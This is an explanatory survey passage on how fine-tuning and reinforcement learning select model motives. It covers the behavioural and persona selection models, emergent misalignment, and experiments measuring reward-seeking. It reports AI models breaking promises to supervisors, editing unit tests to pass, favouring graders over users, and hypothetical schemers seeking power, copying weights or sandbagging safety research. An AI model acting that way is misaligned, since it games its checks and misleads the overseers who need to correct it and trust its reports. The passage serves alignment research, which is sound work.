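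DPO's contribution came from the contrast between preferred and weak responses. When the researchers continued supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone, the score of an earlier version of the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 70.3 to 64.5. Training the model with DPO on the same responses, paired with the weak ones, raised its score to 72.9.

After DPO, the model's outputs had lower entropy, yet it solved more AIME problems when given up to 32 attempts at each. Lower entropy therefore does not necessarily mean that a model can reach fewer solutions. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that first-token probabilities became more concentrated at every stage of open pipelines like this one, but this alone does not show whether the later stages had fewer solutions to select from.

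Some behaviour hardly changes after the first stage. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) tested how Olmo 3 models choose between gambles and found no systematic effect of DPO or reinforcement learning. The first supervised stage may account for most of the difference between the Think and Instruct models.

### Training specialists side by side

In 2026, several developers moved away from a single chain of training stages. Interconnects describes them training a separate specialist for each domain, with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, then combining the specialists into one model through on-policy distillation. If each prompt's teacher is the specialist for its domain, the target for a coding prompt is the coding specialist's distribution, which a later mathematics stage cannot overwrite. The specialists can still interfere with one another because the combined model has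 to fit them all into one set of weights.

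## Does selecting outputs also select the motives behind them?

Two models can give the same answers for different reasons. Suppose response D in the running example is a program that solves a user's problem and passes the automatic tests. One model writes D because the program solves the problem, and another writes D because the program passes the tests. As long as the tests are correct, nobody can tell the two models apart by reading their programs. If a later test contains a mistake, the first model will write a correct program that fails the test, while the second will write an incorrect program that passes it.

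A motive here is a model's tendency to choose whatever actions it predicts will bring about a particular outcome. The word describes how behaviour changes across situations and implies nothing about feelings.

The objectives of supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO all depend on the trained model only through the probabilities it gives to responses to the training prompts. Suppose two models satisfy

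π₁(y | x) = π₂(y | x) for every training prompt x and every response y

Two models that behave identically on the training prompts have the same loss under each objective, whatever they do on other prompts. If developers can think of prompts on which the two would behave differently, and can judge the answers, they can add those prompts to training. This may not work against a model that pursues its reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a model gives the rewarded answer on the new prompts too, provided it correctly anticipates what the grader (whatever process scores the outputs) will reward.

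### What decides between motives that score equally?

Suppose a check passes only D, and the starting model reaches D by thinking about the user's problem in 4% of its responses and by thinking about the tests in 1%. Both routes earn the same reward, so the RLHF target keeps their ratio at 4 to 1 for any positive β. Policy gradients without a penalty increase this ratio, as they do between any two equally good responses. If we treat all other responses as one, the ratio reaches about 127 to 1 by the time the model answers D 99% of the time. If the starting percentages were swapped, thinking about the tests would be the more common route by the same ratio, even with the same reward and prompts.

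Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this "rich-get-richer" dynamics. Pretraining supplies many of the routes. According to *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning can lead a model to apply different strategies from its pretraining data to different problems.

Chance also matters, because training can reinforce only the outputs that the model happens to produce. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B 60 times from the same starting point, on the same prompts in the same order. After each answer, the model scored it from 0 to 9, and that score was the reward. Some models came to claim human-like feelings, some spoke as a party loyalist, and others produced strings of hyphenated nonsense. This is an extreme case, since the reward had no fixed standard and changed along with the model. An ordinary reward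 rules out most of these outcomes, but chance still determines which of the equally high-scoring ones results.

### The behavioural selection model

The behavioural selection model is meant to predict which motives will survive training. Its basic unit is the cognitive pattern, which *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) also recommends for describing language models. A cognitive pattern is a "computation within the AI that influences the AI's actions", such as one that makes a robot reach for any litter near the centre of its view. A motive is one kind of cognitive pattern. A pattern is influential if the AI would often have acted differently without it. Training strengthens patterns that lead to rewarded actions.

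For a coding model that earns reward for passing tests and for pleasing a reward model, the causal graph is roughly

actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term consequences

To estimate how strongly training favours a motive, we work out which actions the motive would produce, then follow the arrows on the graph to see how much those actions help it keep its influence. Three families of motive get the highest possible estimate on this graph.

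| Family | What it pursues | Likely behaviour in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seekers, which include reward-seekers | Reward, or influence for its own sake | Keeps following whatever then determines reward or influence |
| Schemers | A long-term goal that influence would serve | Tries to gain power, which helps with most long-term goals |
| Kludges | A patchwork of narrower aims, such as passing tests in coding tasks and flattering users in chat | Depends on the aims, and may look much like behaviour in training |

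Even motives in the same family can lead to different actions. Suppose developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept, even knowing that the developers would then train the tendency away. A model that pursued influence would refuse, to keep its influence after release.

Schemers may score slightly below the maximum in practice. A schemer might have reason to copy its weights to another computer or hold back on safety research, and if it mistook a test for a real opportunity, developers would catch it. A kludge of narrow aims is at a disadvantage in unfamiliar environments, where none of those aims applies and training strengthens more general motives instead. But if developers use only a handful of reward functions, a kludge with one narrow aim for each may be enough.

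When the reward is flawed, training can select against the motives that developers intend. If the reward model scores a worthless response too highly, as it did response E earlier, a model that serves the user will avoid that response and earn less reward than a model that pursues a high score.

One argument for expecting schemers is that many different long-term goals would lead a model to scheme. Critics respond that the number of such goals is weak evidence unless we also know how easily a neural network learns each one. Another objection is that the first dangerous AI systems will probably be far from optimal, so the patterns already in the starting model may matter more than which motive would score best.

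Another objection is that developers also shape motives with text, for example by training an AI on descriptions of its intended character. The model's proponents reply, correctly, that it covers any process that strengthens some patterns over others. But the simple graph is then not enough to predict motives, because someone has to work out which patterns each document strengthens. The graph also assumes a clear line between training and deployment. If an AI keeps learning after release, its motives can keep changing, so a prediction has to specify a time.

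In a later clarification, the model's proponents accepted that it leaves out reflection. A capable AI might think about its own motives and revise them, and they acknowledged that this could be the main influence on what it ends up pursuing. They also expect AIs that communicate and share memories to affect one another's motives, much as culture has given people motives that natural selection alone does not explain.

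### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) start from pretraining instead of reward. To predict text, a base model has to model the people and characters who produce it. Post-training then refines one character, the Assistant, which users mostly interact with. To predict how training on response y to prompt x will change the Assistant, the researchers ask what sort of character would say y in response to x, because training makes the Assistant more like that character.

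Each training example can be treated as evidence about the Assistant's character. Suppose a model starts with a 99% probability that the Assistant is careful and a 1% probability that it is malicious. A careful assistant puts a security flaw into code 2% of the time, and a malicious one does so 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one flawed example raises the probability of malice to 29%, and a second raises it to 94%. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters might write it 80% of the time, and the probability of malice would stay at 1%.

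These numbers are invented, but the pattern matches experiments that Marks and colleagues review. In one case of emergent misalignment, models trained to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests also expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. The broad misbehaviour did not appear when researchers kept the same code but changed the prompts to ask for insecure code, a technique called inoculation prompting. In a harmless example of narrow training affecting other behaviour, a model that learned to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were living in the nineteenth century.

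Training a model on statements about a character can have similar effects to training it on examples of the character's behaviour. Researchers trained one model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German", without any examples of Pangolin's responses. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German.

Researchers identified the feature, or recurring pattern of internal activity, that most strongly controlled emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. Misbehaviour increased when they strengthened the feature and decreased when they suppressed it. The feature was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. This fits the finding, described earlier, that training which causes emergent misalignment amplifies directions already present in Qwen.

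The behavioural selection model can also explain inoculation prompting. When the prompt asks for insecure code, a motive to follow instructions already produces the trained response, so training need not strengthen a malicious motive. The persona selection model adds a prediction of which traits go together. For example, people who write about malicious characters connect insecure code with world domination, although nothing in the reward for insecure code does.

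### How much does the persona explain?

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant's character fully explains an AI assistant's behavior. At one extreme, the network is only a simulator, and any goals belong to the characters it simulates. At the other, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant to achieve them. In between, training might produce a simple mechanism that switches between characters.

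Their example of switching shows how little outputs may reveal about the motives behind them. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate a version of Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The answers would be the same either way, but if the network switches to Bob, the system misleads users even though neither character is lying.

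One experiment counts against the view that a trained model is purely a simulator. A user's message offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 a coin flip, with heads meaning a probability exercise and tails meaning a program to help poison a city's water supply. The researchers cut the message off just before the result and had the model complete it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the trained model favoured the outcome it preferred, while its base model typically gave each side about 50%. The coin's result was part of the user's message, so the Assistant's preferences had affected text outside its own replies. The network might have acquired preferences itself, or the Assistant's traits might have spread to everything the network writes.

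Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect the persona to explain much of a model's behaviour. Post-training may mostly bring out abilities that the base model already has, and reusing an existing character is an easy way to fit the training data. Both reasons could weaken as developers do more reinforcement learning, which can produce goal-directed behaviour without any existing characters, as it did in game-playing systems trained from random weights. The researchers did not find the persona model less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they describe this as an intuitive judgement.

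### Testing whether a model follows its grader

Reward-seeking is different from reward-hacking, which means earning reward through actions that the designers did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a game-playing agent that hacked its reward by steering a boat in circles to collect points, even though it had no concept of reward. Conversely, a model might decide not to hard-code the answers to tests because a grader would probably notice. It behaves as intended, but only because of what it expects the grader to reward.

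Højmark and colleagues tested for reward-seeking by changing what models believed about their graders and measuring how the models' behaviour changed. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt was unreliable because models sometimes recognised the test and chose the answer they thought would look good. The researchers instead fine-tuned each model on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos, that presented the preference as fact but never showed an AI acting on it.

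A model that learned only about the grader might assume that users wanted the same thing. Each set of documents therefore described two authorities with opposite preferences. In one version, the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and users preferred single ones, and in the other the preferences were reversed. The measure of reward-seeking is

gap = log-odds of double quotes when the grader prefers them − log-odds of double quotes when users prefer them

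A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers also tested two other harmless coding style choices. In other tests, the grader conflicted with either OpenAI's leadership or fictional European laws.

They first tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. In most comparisons, the method correctly identified whom the version had been trained to please. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The original model already favoured the grader, and the extra training may not have fully reversed that.

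They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints against all three other authorities. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little, though they should also have grown if later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and the results were mixed on the other two.

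Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who demanded honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise and the gap in log-odds calculated from these rates.

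| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint had broken its promise close to 87% of the time. Learning that OpenAI's leaders insisted on honesty barely changed this rate when the grader wanted the task done, but learning that the grader wanted honesty reduced it nearly to zero. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model had to falsify reports to succeed.

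Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to edit unit tests after Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained them with rewards for passing those tests. When choosing between two ways of writing loops, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while the version that edited tests shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the training had apparently taught the models something broader than how to edit them.

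The results are limited because the evidence of growth during training comes from a single run and most of the tasks were short. The method also does not show whether a model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, so a reward-seeker and a schemer could get the same score. It does distinguish both from a model that does what its developers intend, which ordinary evaluations may not do.

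*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the effect in an open model, Olmo 3, using versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs in a way that affected its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model would be ambiguous, because they had to revise the documents and training settings many times to get reliable results.

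### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Varied training data usually helps a model learn the intended behaviour rather than a shortcut. But if the shortcut is to work out what the grader wants, varied data may teach the shortcut instead, because that strategy works on almost every task.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. They tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups and models. Such measurements could help test the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

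A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose training covers N environments equally often. In each one, the model starts with a 10% chance of using a trick that works only there, a 1% chance of working out what the grader wants, and an 89% chance of failing. Both strategies always earn a reward of 1. Each trick has its own logit, which changes only when its environment comes up. Reward-seeking has one logit, which changes in every environment. If exact policy gradients act on these logits and the logit for failure stays fixed, the results at 99% success are:

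| Number of environments | Local tricks | Reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.0% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 90% | 9% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 98.8% |

Reward-seeking wins when the number of environments, N, is larger than the starting ratio of tricks to reward-seeking, which is 10 to 1 here. If reward-seeking had started ten times rarer, it would have needed more than 100 environments. The toy model in *Physics of RL* has the same kind of trade-off, where enough variety can make up for a very low starting probability.

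The calculation leaves out much that could change the result. A habit of solving the user's problem also works in many environments, so variety would favour it too. A model that reasons about the grader can also misjudge what the grader rewards, which would lower its reward. Variety therefore favours general motives over narrow ones, but which general motive becomes dominant depends on how common each was at the start, how well each scores, and how readily learning it in one environment carries over to others.

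Training can also spread traits that developers want. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and acceptance of correction in realistic scenarios. After 100 steps of GRPO, GPT-OSS-20B scored better on these traits in new domains and on broader alignment tests, and hostile prompts were less likely to push it out of character. The effect was much weaker in other models. These tests measure behaviour, so a model could also have improved on them by learning to recognise what alignment graders reward.

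### What demonstrations, preference pairs and rewards leave open

Demonstrations specify the whole text of a response, so they can include the reasons for an action as well as the action itself. Højmark and colleagues used this to build their three test versions of gpt-oss-120b. They told the original model to serve one authority and kept the runs in which it did so. They then removed the instruction and had the model rewrite its reasoning to present pleasing that authority as its own aim. After supervised fine-tuning on these runs, the preference also appeared in coding tasks outside the training data. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore produce something that acts like a motive, although the researchers suspect that it was shallower than one learned through extensive reinforcement learning. Demonstrations without reasoning specify the motive less fully, since many kinds of writer could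 have produced the same code.

A preference pair provides evidence about the difference between two responses. Suppose a company wants its assistant to keep some instructions confidential. "I can't share that" and "I don't know" both protect the secret, but the second is a lie. Marks and colleagues predict that training a model to say it doesn't know would make the Assistant more willing to lie in general. If their account also holds for DPO, training on a pair in which the first reply is preferred should discourage lying. But the label doesn't show whether the rater cared about honesty or just liked the wording. The DPO loss could also be just as low if both replies became rare and the model started to reveal the secret.

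Ordinary DPO trains on fixed responses, so the model is never rewarded for trying a strategy of its own. This may make reward-seeking less likely, but a model could still, in principle, fit the preference pairs by learning to predict what raters approve of. Højmark and colleagues did not test DPO's effect on reward-seeking.

Rewarding only the final answer does not constrain how the model reaches it, so the starting model and chance have the most influence on the route. The direct evidence that training increases reward-seeking comes from reinforcement learning, mostly on coding tasks, which often have obvious signs of an automatic grader. Højmark and colleagues note that a chat model trained with RLHF might instead be most sensitive to rewards in conversation, which they did not measure. Adding a KL penalty does not determine which of several equally rewarded motives the model learns, because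 the optimal policy under the penalty keeps their relative odds from the reference policy.

Those odds depend on pretraining and on any earlier fine-tuning. Geodesic therefore studies the alignment of models just before heavy reinforcement learning begins. Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories about admirable AIs to the training data. They cite an experiment in which including more descriptions of well-behaved AIs in pretraining made the assistant better behaved after post-training. Including more descriptions of malicious AIs had the opposite effect.
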